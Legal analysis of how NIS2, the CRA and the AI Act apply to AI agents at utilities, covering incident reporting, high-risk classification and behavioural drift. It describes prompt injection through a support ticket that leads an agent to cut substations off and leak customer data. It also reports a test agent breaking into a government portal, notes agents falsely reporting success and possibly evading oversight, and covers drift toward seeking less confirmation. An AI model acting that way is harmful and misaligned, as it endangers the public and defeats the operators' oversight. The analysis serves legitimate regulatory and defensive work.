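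For other sectors, the directive leaves the thresholds largely to the member states, as ENISA's *Incident Reporting* notes. In Belgium, the national cybersecurity agency's *NIS2 Notification Guide* (CCB, 2025) explains how to judge whether an incident is significant. The law firm CMS's summary, *Belgian NIS 2 cybersecurity authority releases guidelines on incident reporting obligations*, gives a loss threshold of €250,000 or 5 percent of turnover, whichever is lower. An incident can also be significant if users lose access for at least an hour and the entity cannot tell how many users are affected. A Belgian distributor with a turnover of €90 million would therefore report a deletion that cost it €300,000, but the same loss at a cloud company of that size would not reach the Commission's threshold.

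Italy defines types of incident instead of amounts. Essential entities must report four:

- loss of confidentiality of their data towards the outside;
- loss of integrity of their data with an effect outside the organisation;
- a breach of the service levels that the entity has set for itself;
- access to their data without authorisation or through abuse of granted privileges.

Important entities have to report only the first three types. ACN (2025) kept the same four for essential entities in an annex it issued in December.

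ACN illustrates the third type with an online booking service that must be available 99 percent of each day, so a failure longer than 14 minutes and 24 seconds breaches the service level. If the distributor set the same level for its outage page, an agent that spent 15 minutes restarting the wrong server would cause a reportable incident. At 95 percent, the limit would be 72 minutes. The entity therefore partly decides how much it has to report, although it would have to defend a very low level to its supervisor.

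Under the fourth type, an Italian distributor might have to report an incident if its agent read payroll files unrelated to its task, even if no data left the company. ACN lets entities detect such access with their own indicators, such as a limit on the number of database queries per user. An agent can easily make more queries in a minute than a clerk makes in a week, so it needs a separate limit.

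### The three reports and the notice to customers

From the moment it becomes aware of a significant incident, an entity has 24 hours to submit an early warning and 72 hours to submit an incident notification, as under the CRA. Trust service providers have only 24 hours for the notification if the incident affects their trust services.

The early warning only has to make the CSIRT aware of the incident and let the distributor ask for help. The CSIRT should respond within 24 hours where possible, with advice on limiting the damage if the distributor wants it. The notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces of an attack that the distributor has found. The Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reports in May 2026, according to *The NIS 2 Directive*, an unofficial website about the law. Reporting an incident does not by itself increase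 the distributor's liability.

The final report is due within a month of the notification. It covers the incident's impact, its likely cause, the measures taken and any effects in other countries. If the incident is still going on then, the distributor sends a progress report instead, and sends the final report within a month of finishing its response.

The cause can be hard to establish when a language model selected the action. Engineers might replay the night's alert 20 times on a copy of the agent without seeing the deletion again. For the cause, the directive requires the distributor to report only the threat or root cause "likely" to have triggered the incident. The distributor could report that the agent had a permission it did not need, or that nobody had tested the new version of its model.

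Where appropriate, the distributor must also tell its customers without undue delay about a significant incident that is likely to harm the service they receive. If the outage page is down, it could give them a telephone number to use instead. A separate rule covers significant cyber threats, which may not have caused an incident yet. Where applicable, the distributor must tell customers who might be affected how to protect themselves, free of charge and in plain language. For example, if attackers are hiding instructions in messages to utilities' agents to collect addresses, the distributor could warn customers about fake bills.

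### When the distributor becomes aware

The Commission's regulation explains when the companies it covers become "aware" of an incident. A company that detects a suspicious event, or hears of one from someone else, must assess it promptly. It becomes aware when this assessment gives it reasonable certainty, as a manufacturer does under the CRA. ACN similarly starts the deadlines when an entity has objective evidence of an incident, which may come from an outside warning, a call to the helpdesk or a monitoring system.

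With an agent, the first record of an incident may be one that the agent made. Suppose its log shows that it deleted a table at 3:04, and an engineer reads the log at nine. The more natural view is that the distributor becomes aware when someone with responsibility has assessed the event, because the log entry doesn't show whether anyone needed the data. One could argue instead that the distributor was aware at 3:04, because the information was in its own systems and it should not gain time by leaving its alarms to software.

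The distributor still cannot ignore its alarms. Article 21 requires it to handle incidents properly, and a company that left an alarm unread for a weekend would have trouble showing that it did. The risk of missing an incident is greatest if an agent sorts the alarms and closes those it considers resolved, since agents sometimes report success when a task has failed. A distributor should send alarms about an agent's own actions to a person, or at least to a program the agent cannot influence.

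### Telling a mistake from an attack

The distributor's server log may show only that the agent's account deleted a table. The entry would look the same whether the agent made a mistake, followed instructions planted in text it read, or had its key stolen. To tell these causes apart, the distributor also needs the agent's own record, which the agent's vendor may hold. That record should include every tool call and the source of every text the agent read.

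If the agent's record contains no call that matches the deletion, someone else probably used its key. If there is a matching call, and the agent had just read a customer's message ordering it to delete the table, prompt injection is the likely cause. If there is a matching call but no such message, the best guess is that the agent made a mistake, but the instruction may have been in its stored memory for weeks.

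Even an instruction in the text does not prove malice. For example, a supplier's bulletin might tell engineers to delete an old table before installing an update, and the agent might delete the wrong one. In the early warning, the entity only has to state whether it suspects a malicious act, so the distributor can report a suspicion on the first day and correct it in the notification.

Records can be compared reliably only if the systems that produce them have matching clocks. The Commission's annex calls for synchronised time sources as far as feasible and, where appropriate, a record of when anyone starts, stops or pauses logging. It also requires companies to keep evidence from their response to an incident. The agent's own explanation is poor evidence. Mallett reports that Cursor apologised after the deletion, but a language model's apology is more generated text and does not establish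 why the model chose the command.

### An agent in a government portal

*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) describes an incident in which the victim had almost none of these records. On 18 June 2026, an agent in an internal OpenAI test had to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and gained the ability to write files to its server. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the government, on 10 September, through a general public inbox at the agency that runs the portal. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, which are in a separate system.

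NIS2 does not bind Australia, but a central government agency in the EU that ran such a portal would normally be an essential entity. It would probably have to treat the break-in as an incident, because once an outsider can write to a server, the agency cannot be sure the data on it is intact until someone has checked. If no file had changed, a lawyer could still argue that the agent compromised nothing.

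Whether the incident was significant is less certain. Losing a statistics portal would not severely disrupt health insurance, but the agent could have done so if it was able to reach more important systems from there. The Commission's criteria, which do not bind ministries, cover unauthorised access that is successful, "suspectedly malicious" and capable of causing severe disruption. Officials would have suspected malice if they had found an unknown intruder in June, but might not have if they learned in September that a test had gone wrong. In Italy, unauthorised access to the agency's data would be enough to require a report.

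The agency's deadlines would have started no earlier than 10 September, when the message arrived, and perhaps only after someone had read and assessed it. It would have had no duty to report during the 84 days before that, because it did not know what had happened. Even if NIS2 covered OpenAI, Article 23 would not have required the company to warn the agency, because the article concerns incidents that affect the reporting entity's own services. Stone argues that developers should have a legal duty to disclose, since they hold almost all the evidence that a victim needs.

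Unlike the distributor, the agency did not deploy the agent that caused the trouble. The same test applies to both, because NIS2's definition of an incident does not depend on who owns the software. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reported similar activity against American government bodies. If an EU ministry had blocked an attempt like the one on the education website, that would have been a near miss.

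### Near misses and voluntary reports

NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not materialise. Entities do not have to report near misses or incidents that are not significant, but Article 30 lets them do so voluntarily. Organisations outside NIS2 may report near misses too. In the Netherlands, where the *Cyberbeveiligingswet* (2026) implements the directive, the national cybersecurity centre (NCSC) says that any organisation can make a voluntary report.

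Authorities would learn of many agent failures only in this way. Good security turns incidents into near misses, for example when a firewall stops the agent from sending out addresses or an engineer refuses its request to delete the backups. The better a distributor controls its agent, the fewer of the agent's bad decisions it has to report, even though other users of the same model would want to know about them. Deletions that are quickly repaired may also stay below the thresholds, and wrong advice may not count as an incident.

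*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells security products for AI, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The total suggests that such failures are not rare, but it does not show how many would have been significant under NIS2.

Under Article 30, a voluntary report must not lead to obligations that the distributor would not otherwise have had, although criminal investigations may still follow. In Belgium, a voluntary report cannot lead to an inspection either, according to DNS Belgium's *Notification requirement for registrars*. But reporting takes staff time and may embarrass the distributor, and authorities may deal with mandatory reports first.

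Voluntary reports could still help reveal a pattern. Every three months, each country sends ENISA anonymised figures on the incidents and near misses it receives reports of, and ENISA shares its findings with the member states every six months. Article 30 already provides the kind of channel Csernatoni and Pawlak want for anomalous agent behaviour, but it depends on companies choosing to use it.

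Article 29 offers a faster route by letting entities share details of near misses directly with one another and with their suppliers. If the distributor's agent follows a planted instruction and a firewall blocks the resulting action, the distributor could warn the vendor's other customers the same day.

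## Where the AI Act overlaps with the cybersecurity laws and where it leaves gaps

Most of the AI Act's rules on security, logs and human oversight apply only to high-risk AI systems. An agent can hold administrator rights on every server at an electricity distributor without being high-risk, because classification depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do and very little on what it can access. NIS2 is therefore the main source of security duties for many agents. If an agent is high-risk, the AI Act adds further duties, some of which overlap with the CRA or NIS2.

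### When a utility's agent is high-risk

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it may have one of the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex, which matters most to a utility, covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

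The AI Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves only purposes unrelated to safety, such as automation, service efficiency or convenience when these have no safety role. Article 6(1b) makes an exception to that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

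The distributor's agent automates restarting the outage server and closing tickets. If customers use the outage page to report fallen cables, a lawyer might argue that a broken page endangers customers, but that argument is weak as long as they can also report the cables by phone.

The most detailed official guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines would not bind courts even in final form, and the help desk's page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), gave 23 July as the end of the consultation. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the critical-infrastructure category in the draft as a narrow gateway. A safety component has to protect the physical integrity of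 the infrastructure directly. The European Commission's examples, as McCann FitzGerald sort most of them, show where that leaves common systems:

| AI system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Guards a site's perimeter with cameras, radar or drones | Yes |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage but takes no action | No |
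| Forecasts demand for electricity | No |
| Watches the grid's communication networks for cyberattacks and alerts staff | No |
| Manages trouble tickets for digital infrastructure | No |

The distributor's agent resembles the ticket system, so it would probably not be high-risk. Other cases are harder to classify. In the draft, an anomaly detector that supports shutdown decisions is high-risk, but a system that sends outage warnings to the same control room is not. The Commission excludes the warning system partly because it does not act on its own, so a false alarm cannot cause an outage. That reasoning would not apply to an agent that switched loads itself.

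The draft also has a condition that Annex III does not mention. According to McCann FitzGerald, the organisation using the system must be a designated "critical entity" under the directive on the resilience of critical entities. The 400-person distributor is essential under NIS2 because of its size, but the state decides separately whether to designate it as critical. If it has not, an agent that opens circuit breakers in the distributor's control room would not be high-risk, although the same agent at a designated distributor would be. A court could well reject this condition, since a wrongly opened breaker is equally dangerous in both places. The condition is also awkward for vendors because a customer need not tell them that it is a critical entity, though it can demand high-risk compliance in its procurement documents.

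A recital in the AI Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. One of the European Commission's examples, a system that detects overweight loads on weak bridges, is high-risk partly because the bridge can operate without it. Read literally, the recital would exclude an agent that runs the grid from this category, because the grid would depend on it. Article 6(1b) could avoid this result, since the failure of such an agent would plainly endanger people.

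The provider first assesses whether its own system is high-risk, and market surveillance authorities can check that assessment. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category with one line in its terms of service. If it advertises an agent for "every system in your utility", the agent's intended purpose includes high-risk uses, particularly where these are feasible and foreseeable. To exclude those uses, the provider would have to describe the agent's limits clearly and consistently in its manuals, contracts and sales material. This matters for agents because companies often sell them as able to do almost anything.

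### Security agents with wide access

Suppose the distributor buys a second agent, which looks for intruders and disconnects infected machines. It needs administrator rights on office and control-room servers, so it has more power than the agent that restarts the outage page. It is still less likely to be high-risk, because under the recital on critical infrastructure, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The Commission's draft follows the recital.

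There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Many firewalls and virus scanners now use machine learning, and without the exclusion a utility might need a new assessment under the AI Act before updating one. The Commission also wants utilities to adopt AI defences faster. But the exclusion is based on an agent's purpose and doesn't account for its access, which determines how much damage it can do. If the security agent mistakes a control server for an infected machine and disconnects it, operators may be unable to monitor their substations during a storm.

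The European Commission's example is a monitoring system that only alerts security staff and operates independently of the technology that controls the physical grid. An agent that can disconnect control servers differs in both respects, so the example gives the agent's vendor little support.

The vendor's position has been even weaker since July. The cybersecurity exclusion appears only in a recital, which can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Article 6(1b) is part of the Act itself and has no exception for cybersecurity. Legislators adopted it seven weeks after the Commission published its draft, so the draft's examples may need to be reconsidered. The vendor could reply that Annex III still requires a provider to intend its system as a safety component, and that nobody intends a virus-hunting agent to be one. That argument probably succeeds for an agent confined to the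 office network, but it is uncertain whether it succeeds for one that can switch off control systems.

If the exclusion applies, the AI Act does very little for this agent's security. The limits on its permissions come from Article 21 of NIS2, and its vendor has design duties from December 2027 if the agent is a product under the CRA.

Nannini and colleagues identify a gap for agents that are not high-risk. The CRA requires vendors to protect software against attackers, but it does not require that an agent working normally cause no harm to people. According to their paper, no other EU law sets such a requirement in advance for purely digital agents. This is slightly overstated for essential entities, because NIS2's all-hazards approach covers an agent's own mistakes. But NIS2 makes the distributor responsible for managing that risk, and the distributor can restrict the agent or turn it off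 but usually cannot repair it.

### Hospitals, benefits offices and personnel departments

An essential entity's agent outside the control room can be high-risk even if it is not a safety component. A hospital agent that suggests diagnoses is usually a medical device, and it is high-risk if an outside body must assess it. Annex III separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues label clinical agents high-risk "by definition", but their category includes scheduling, and an agent that only books appointments is not normally a medical device.

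Under Annex III of the AI Act, an agent is high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess who is entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. An agent that a bank uses to assess people's creditworthiness is also high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. In employment, Annex III covers agents used for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks based on someone's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating workers.

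An IT agent could come under the employment entry by accident. The entry does not apply if the distributor's agent pages whichever engineer is on the rota, but it could apply if the agent learns that one engineer answers faster and starts giving her the urgent tickets, because it is then allocating tasks according to individual behaviour. A security agent that scores employees to find possible insider threats may also be monitoring and evaluating their conduct. The cybersecurity exclusion would not help its provider, because the exclusion limits the meaning of "safety component", a term the employment entry does not use.

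Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed use but do not materially influence decisions. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, another law firm's summary, gives classifying documents and reorganising information as examples. An agent can easily lose this exemption if its tasks expand. Sorting benefit applications into folders is preparatory work, but an agent that also rejects those with a missing form is deciding cases. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, which probably rules out the agent that scores employees. Adding a person at the end of the process is not a reliable fix either, because the Commission, according to Cuatrecasas, takes the view that human involvement does not prevent a system from being high-risk.

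### Attacks, errors and the link to the CRA

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Article 15(4) covers robustness, meaning resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Nannini and colleagues cite it for cybersecurity, but in the adopted Act the cybersecurity rule is in Article 15(5), which requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model.

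The CRA can help a vendor prove compliance with Article 15(5), the cybersecurity rule, but not with Article 15(4). Suppose a vendor sells a designated utility an agent that opens a breaker when the agent detects a dangerous fault. If an attacker plants text that makes the agent open the wrong breaker, the failure concerns Article 15(5), but if the agent opens the wrong one because two sensors disagree, it concerns Article 15(4).

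That help comes from Article 12 of the CRA. Under the European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), a product that is also a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

- The product meets the security requirements in Part I of the CRA's first annex.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet Part II of that annex.
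- The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Nannini and colleagues write that CRA compliance substitutes for compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. It does so only if the declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. According to a recital, the manufacturer's risk assessment under the CRA should cover attempts to change an AI system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A vendor that checked its encryption and passwords but never tested the agent with planted instructions would have trouble showing the protection Article 15 requires.

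This link does not apply to high-risk agents that fall outside the CRA. Agents that people reach only through a website are generally outside it, and so are medical devices. Their providers have to prove compliance with Article 15 directly. The rule is meant to avoid duplicated work, but it may not cover the agents that most influence a hospital's patients.

The AI Act's assessment procedure generally applies to the cybersecurity requirements of both laws. For a safety component in the electricity supply, that procedure is internal control, in which the provider checks its own system. The CRA makes an exception for "important" and "critical" products that need stricter assessment under its own rules. If the breaker agent were part of a network management system, which is an important product, and no suitable harmonised standard covered it, an outside assessor would examine its cybersecurity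 under the CRA. The vendor would still assess accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight itself.

Without the exception, a company could avoid an outside security check by adding a high-risk AI function to its product. Even with the exception, the rules oddly require an outside check of whether an attacker can take over the breaker, but not of whether the agent opens the right one.

### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

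Article 15(5) requires "appropriate" technical solutions but gives engineers little detail. A draft European standard, prEN 18282, is meant to supply it. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

In early 2026 prEN 18282 was still a working draft and had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote. Even after publication, the presumption of conformity begins only when the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal.

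The draft addresses agents to some extent. Nannini and colleagues cite it as the source of their example of an email agent that needs only read access, and report that it flags open-ended code execution as a risk. But two of the main catalogues of attacks on agents, OWASP's list and the survey by Kim and colleagues, appeared too late to influence the text. Nannini and colleagues also find that the wider set of AI Act standards does not cover agents that delegate to other agents, carry memory between sessions, or connect to tools nobody listed in advance. A vendor that follows every standard could therefore still have to work out how to secure an agent's memory.

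The CRA's general technical standards will not fill that gap, because they deal with conventional weaknesses such as poor authentication. Most of them are due on 30 October 2027, about six weeks before the CRA's main duties begin. Different committees are writing these standards and prEN 18282, and Nannini and colleagues found no published mapping between the two. The AI Omnibus directs the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together, but only for the laws listed in the AI Act's Annex I, which does not include the CRA.

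### What Article 26 adds for deployers

Article 15 binds providers, while most of the duties of an organisation that uses a high-risk agent are in Article 26. Several of those duties resemble what an essential entity already does under NIS2.

| Subject | Article 26 of the AI Act | Closest NIS2 measure | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Use the system as the provider's instructions direct | Secure configuration and maintenance | Complementary |
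| Human oversight | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system | Staff training, but no overseer for each system | Missing from NIS2 |
| Monitoring | Monitor the system, and suspend it if it may endanger health, safety or rights | Monitoring and incident handling | Mostly duplicated |
| Logs | Keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months | Logging, with no fixed period in the directive | Duplicated, but with a minimum period |
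| Input data | Make sure that data under the deployer's control is relevant and representative | None | Missing from NIS2 |
| Workers | Inform affected staff and their representatives before using the system at work | None | Missing from NIS2 |
| Serious incidents | Inform the provider and authorities | Reports of significant incidents | Complementary |
| Access rights | None | Least privilege and separate accounts | Missing from Article 26 |
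| Suppliers | None | Security of the supply chain | Missing from Article 26 |
| Continuity | None | Backups, recovery and crisis plans | Missing from Article 26 |

The missing entries on access rights matter most for security. A utility could follow the provider's instructions, appoint a qualified overseer and keep every log, yet run its agent on an account that can delete the backups. NIS2 would forbid this, but Article 26 would not clearly do so unless the instructions did. The cybersecurity law therefore does more to limit the damage, even for a high-risk agent.

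Human oversight is the AI Act's most useful addition. A distributor can meet NIS2 with good alarms and an on-call rota, without naming anyone who understands a particular agent and has the authority to stop it. Article 26 requires such a person, though they don't necessarily have to approve every action. Nannini and colleagues explain that the type of oversight depends on the provider's analysis of the remaining risk. Reviewing actions afterwards may be enough if they are harmless or easy to undo, but not if an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk.

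A dangerous fault may need a response within a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve each of the breaker agent's actions. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that overseers can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. To avoid this, the provider could fix in advance which breakers the agent may open, and the utility could give the engineer a switch that disables the agent.

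The limits have to work even if the model resists them. Nannini and colleagues point out that a model may have learned to evade oversight, either from examples in its training text or because training rewarded results that were easier to reach unobserved. An instruction to accept oversight would then be unreliable for the same reason as an instruction not to delete files.

An essential entity cannot treat compliance with NIS2 as compliance with Article 26 of the AI Act, because neither law contains a presumption like the one in the CRA. It can still use the same evidence for both, such as one set of logs and one test of the off switch. Under Article 26, a bank meets the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, but energy companies and hospitals have no equivalent option.

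### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. But an agent may behave differently a year later, even if nobody has changed its code. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace does not meet those requirements and cannot lawfully go on the market.

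Their argument depends on what the Act calls a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), this is a change after a system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues apply the definition to three kinds of change:

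- **Planned adaptation:** the agent picks tools from a documented list or looks up new documents. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- **Continued learning:** the agent updates its model with data from its daily work. This may be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it.
- **Emergent drift:** the agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or stored memory gradually changes its decisions. This is the hardest kind to judge, because there may be no moment at which anyone modified anything.

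Suppose that in the vendor's tests, the breaker agent asked an engineer for confirmation in 12 of every 100 unclear cases. Eight months later, it asks in 3 of every 100. The model, prompt and tools are the same, but the agent's memory now holds hundreds of notes recording that engineers confirmed its earlier proposals. If the vendor saved only the software's version number, it cannot explain the change or tell whether its first assessment still holds. According to Nannini and colleagues, the vendor then fails the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, as well as the duty to monitor the system after sale.

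The Act's text supports them on logging. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. A provider that cannot tell from its logs whether an agent has moved outside its tested behaviour has a compliance problem under that article, whether or not a court would call the drift a modification.

It is less clear that drift is a modification at all. A vendor could argue that the agent's memory is data it reads, so a new note changes the system no more than a new email does. This seems unconvincing when the vendor designed the memory to shape later decisions. Responsibility is also unclear. Article 25 makes a customer the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, but a customer whose engineer only confirms the agent's proposals every night hardly seems to have modified it. Nannini and colleagues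 see a deeper mismatch, because EU product law is designed for changes that happen as separate events, such as a software update, while an agent may change a little every day.

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. A provider could specify, for example, that the agent's confirmation rate may vary between 8 and 16 percent and that the agent stops if the rate leaves that range. It could also prevent much of the drift in the agent's behaviour by clearing the agent's memory each night, fixing the model's version and allowing only listed tools.

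An "untraceable" system fails a traceability requirement almost by definition, so the difficult question is how many agents are untraceable. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original tests, and reassessing it when the difference passes a threshold. They also cite a study by Rath that found drift in groups of agents to be measurable, though it does not grow steadily. This suggests that a careful vendor could trace some drift. But a vendor cannot tell from a change in the confirmation rate whether the agent has become better at judging faults or merely bolder, and there are hardly any validated tests for that.

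Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the requirements were already binding, but after the AI Omnibus the high-risk requirements for critical infrastructure apply only from December 2027, so the conclusion does not hold before then. High-risk systems already on the market by that date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, and an agent's memory may change its behaviour without changing its design. For such an agent, the distributor would have to rely on its own reviews under NIS2.

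### What the AI Omnibus changed and what applies until December 2027

The AI Omnibus postponed both the provider requirements in Article 15 and the deployer duties in Article 26 for high-risk AI systems. They now begin in December 2027 for Annex III uses and in August 2028 for regulated products. A hospital will therefore have to oversee a high-risk triage agent under Article 26 eight months before it has the same duty for a diagnostic agent that is a medical device.

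The exemption for older systems covers every unit of a given type and model if the provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the deadline, according to a recital in the European Union's text. It applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers. So the distributor could buy an older type of agent in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, provided that the design has not changed significantly.

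The AI Omnibus did not change how the AI Act interacts with the CRA. It added a paragraph to Article 42 of the AI Act that repeats the rule from Article 12 of the CRA, but according to its recital, this was only to make the rule more visible. The AI Act's first high-risk duties now begin nine days before the CRA's main duties, which start on 11 December 2027.

Two changes to Article 25 could help a utility that turns an ordinary agent into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider. The original provider must cooperate with the utility, which includes disclosing the agent's known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system, and many vendors will presumably do so. A supplier of a model or tool used in a high-risk system must also agree in writing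 with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider will get. This requirement covers general-purpose models even under an open-source licence, but exempts other publicly available open-source tools. Providers and suppliers that breach these rules can be fined.

Until December 2027, only a few parts of the AI Act apply to an agent at an essential entity. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. An agent that deals with the public must make clear that it is an AI system, and the developer of its model has separate duties. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the AI Omnibus removed the earlier duty to ensure that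 this understanding is sufficient. None of these rules limits what an agent's account can do, so security requirements come from NIS2, or DORA at a bank, and from the CRA's reporting duty for vendors.

There is still little guidance on agents. The help desk's answer is preliminary, and the draft guidance on high-risk classification has no separate test for agents. The European Commission is also preparing guidelines on how responsibility shifts along the supply chain under Article 25. The AI Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26 as well. The Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale, which could cover how a provider should look for drift, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before providers in critical infrastructure will need it.

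## Reporting one event under several laws

If an agent disrupts a grid company's operations and leaks customers' data, the company and the agent's vendor may both have to report the incident, to different authorities and on different deadlines. NIS2 covers the company's services, the CRA covers the vendor's product, and the GDPR covers the customers' data. From December 2027, the AI Act may require another report.

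### What the AI Act counts as a serious incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. For a purchased agent, the provider is normally the vendor. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the authority and any importer or reseller. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty.

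An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) writes that many terms in this definition are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised them for it. For a utility, the most important term is "irreversible". If an agent cuts the control room off from its substations and engineers reconnect them three hours later, the disruption is over. The lost time shouldn't count as irreversible, because then every disruption would be. Damage such as a burnt-out transformer with a one-year delivery time would fit the term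 much better.

NIS2 covers more disruptions than the AI Act, because an incident can be significant under NIS2 if it was capable of causing severe disruption, whereas the AI Act requires actual harm. But the AI Act also covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly, which can include harm from bad advice. Suppose a high-risk agent advises an engineer to switch a power line back on while a repair crew is still working on it, and a crew member is seriously burned. The distributor's data and services may be intact, so there may be no incident under NIS2, but the agent's provider must report a serious incident under the AI Act.

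The provider must report immediately once it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It must report within 15 days at the latest, or within ten days for a death and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so the provider could lose several days if the deployer is slow to report it. If time is short, the provider can send an incomplete report first.

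The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authority, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This could conflict with stopping an attack, since the vendor has to fix an exploited flaw quickly and the distributor will want to delete planted text from the agent's memory. They can avoid most of the conflict by copying the agent, its memory and its logs before they change anything.

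### When the duty starts and who gets relief

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act on 26 September 2025, eight weeks after the Act's deadline. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a page announcing the consultation, gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty. The draft comes with a reporting template that has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system, according to *How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure.

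The AI Omnibus then postponed the high-risk rules. Article 73 is in the Act's chapter on market surveillance, not among the high-risk requirements, so it has arguably applied since August 2026 as planned. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify an agent in critical infrastructure as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so Article 73 cannot cover such agents before then. Even after that date, an older type of agent may stay exempt until its design changes significantly.

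If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73(9) of the AI Act requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the draft guidance also addresses this overlap.

The relief depends on the provider's own duties, so a distributor's NIS2 report would not excuse its vendor. A vendor with 30 staff is normally outside NIS2, and its CRA duties are probably not equivalent, because they cover exploited flaws and damage to a product's security, not injuries caused by a malfunction. A distributor that builds a high-risk agent itself has a better claim to the relief, since it is then the provider and already reports under NIS2. For medical devices, a separate paragraph leaves injuries to the device reporting rules, so only breaches of fundamental rights are reported under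 Article 73.

Developers of models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay under Article 55 of the AI Act. The Commission has published a template for these reports too. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### An attack through a support ticket, hour by hour

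In this example, the distributor has bought an agent that handles support tickets and maintains servers. The agent runs on the distributor's own machines but calls a language model over the internet. The agent's vendor, based in another EU country, sells it as an installed program, so it is a product under the CRA. An attacker sends a ticket whose attachment contains instructions in white text on a white background.

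At 02:10 on a Tuesday, the agent reads the attachment and follows the instructions in it. It shuts down the gateway between the control room and 40 substations, then sends a file on 12,000 customers to an outside address. The file includes a list of homes with medical equipment that needs electricity. The power stays on, because each substation's protection equipment works without the control room, but engineers can't open or close a breaker without driving to it.

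| Time on Tuesday | What happens | Reports that become due |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The agent shuts down the gateway and sends the file | None, because nobody knows yet |
| 03:00 | The on-call engineer confirms that the control room has lost the substations | NIS2: early warning by Wednesday 03:00, notification by Friday 03:00 |
| 05:10 | Engineers restore remote control | None |
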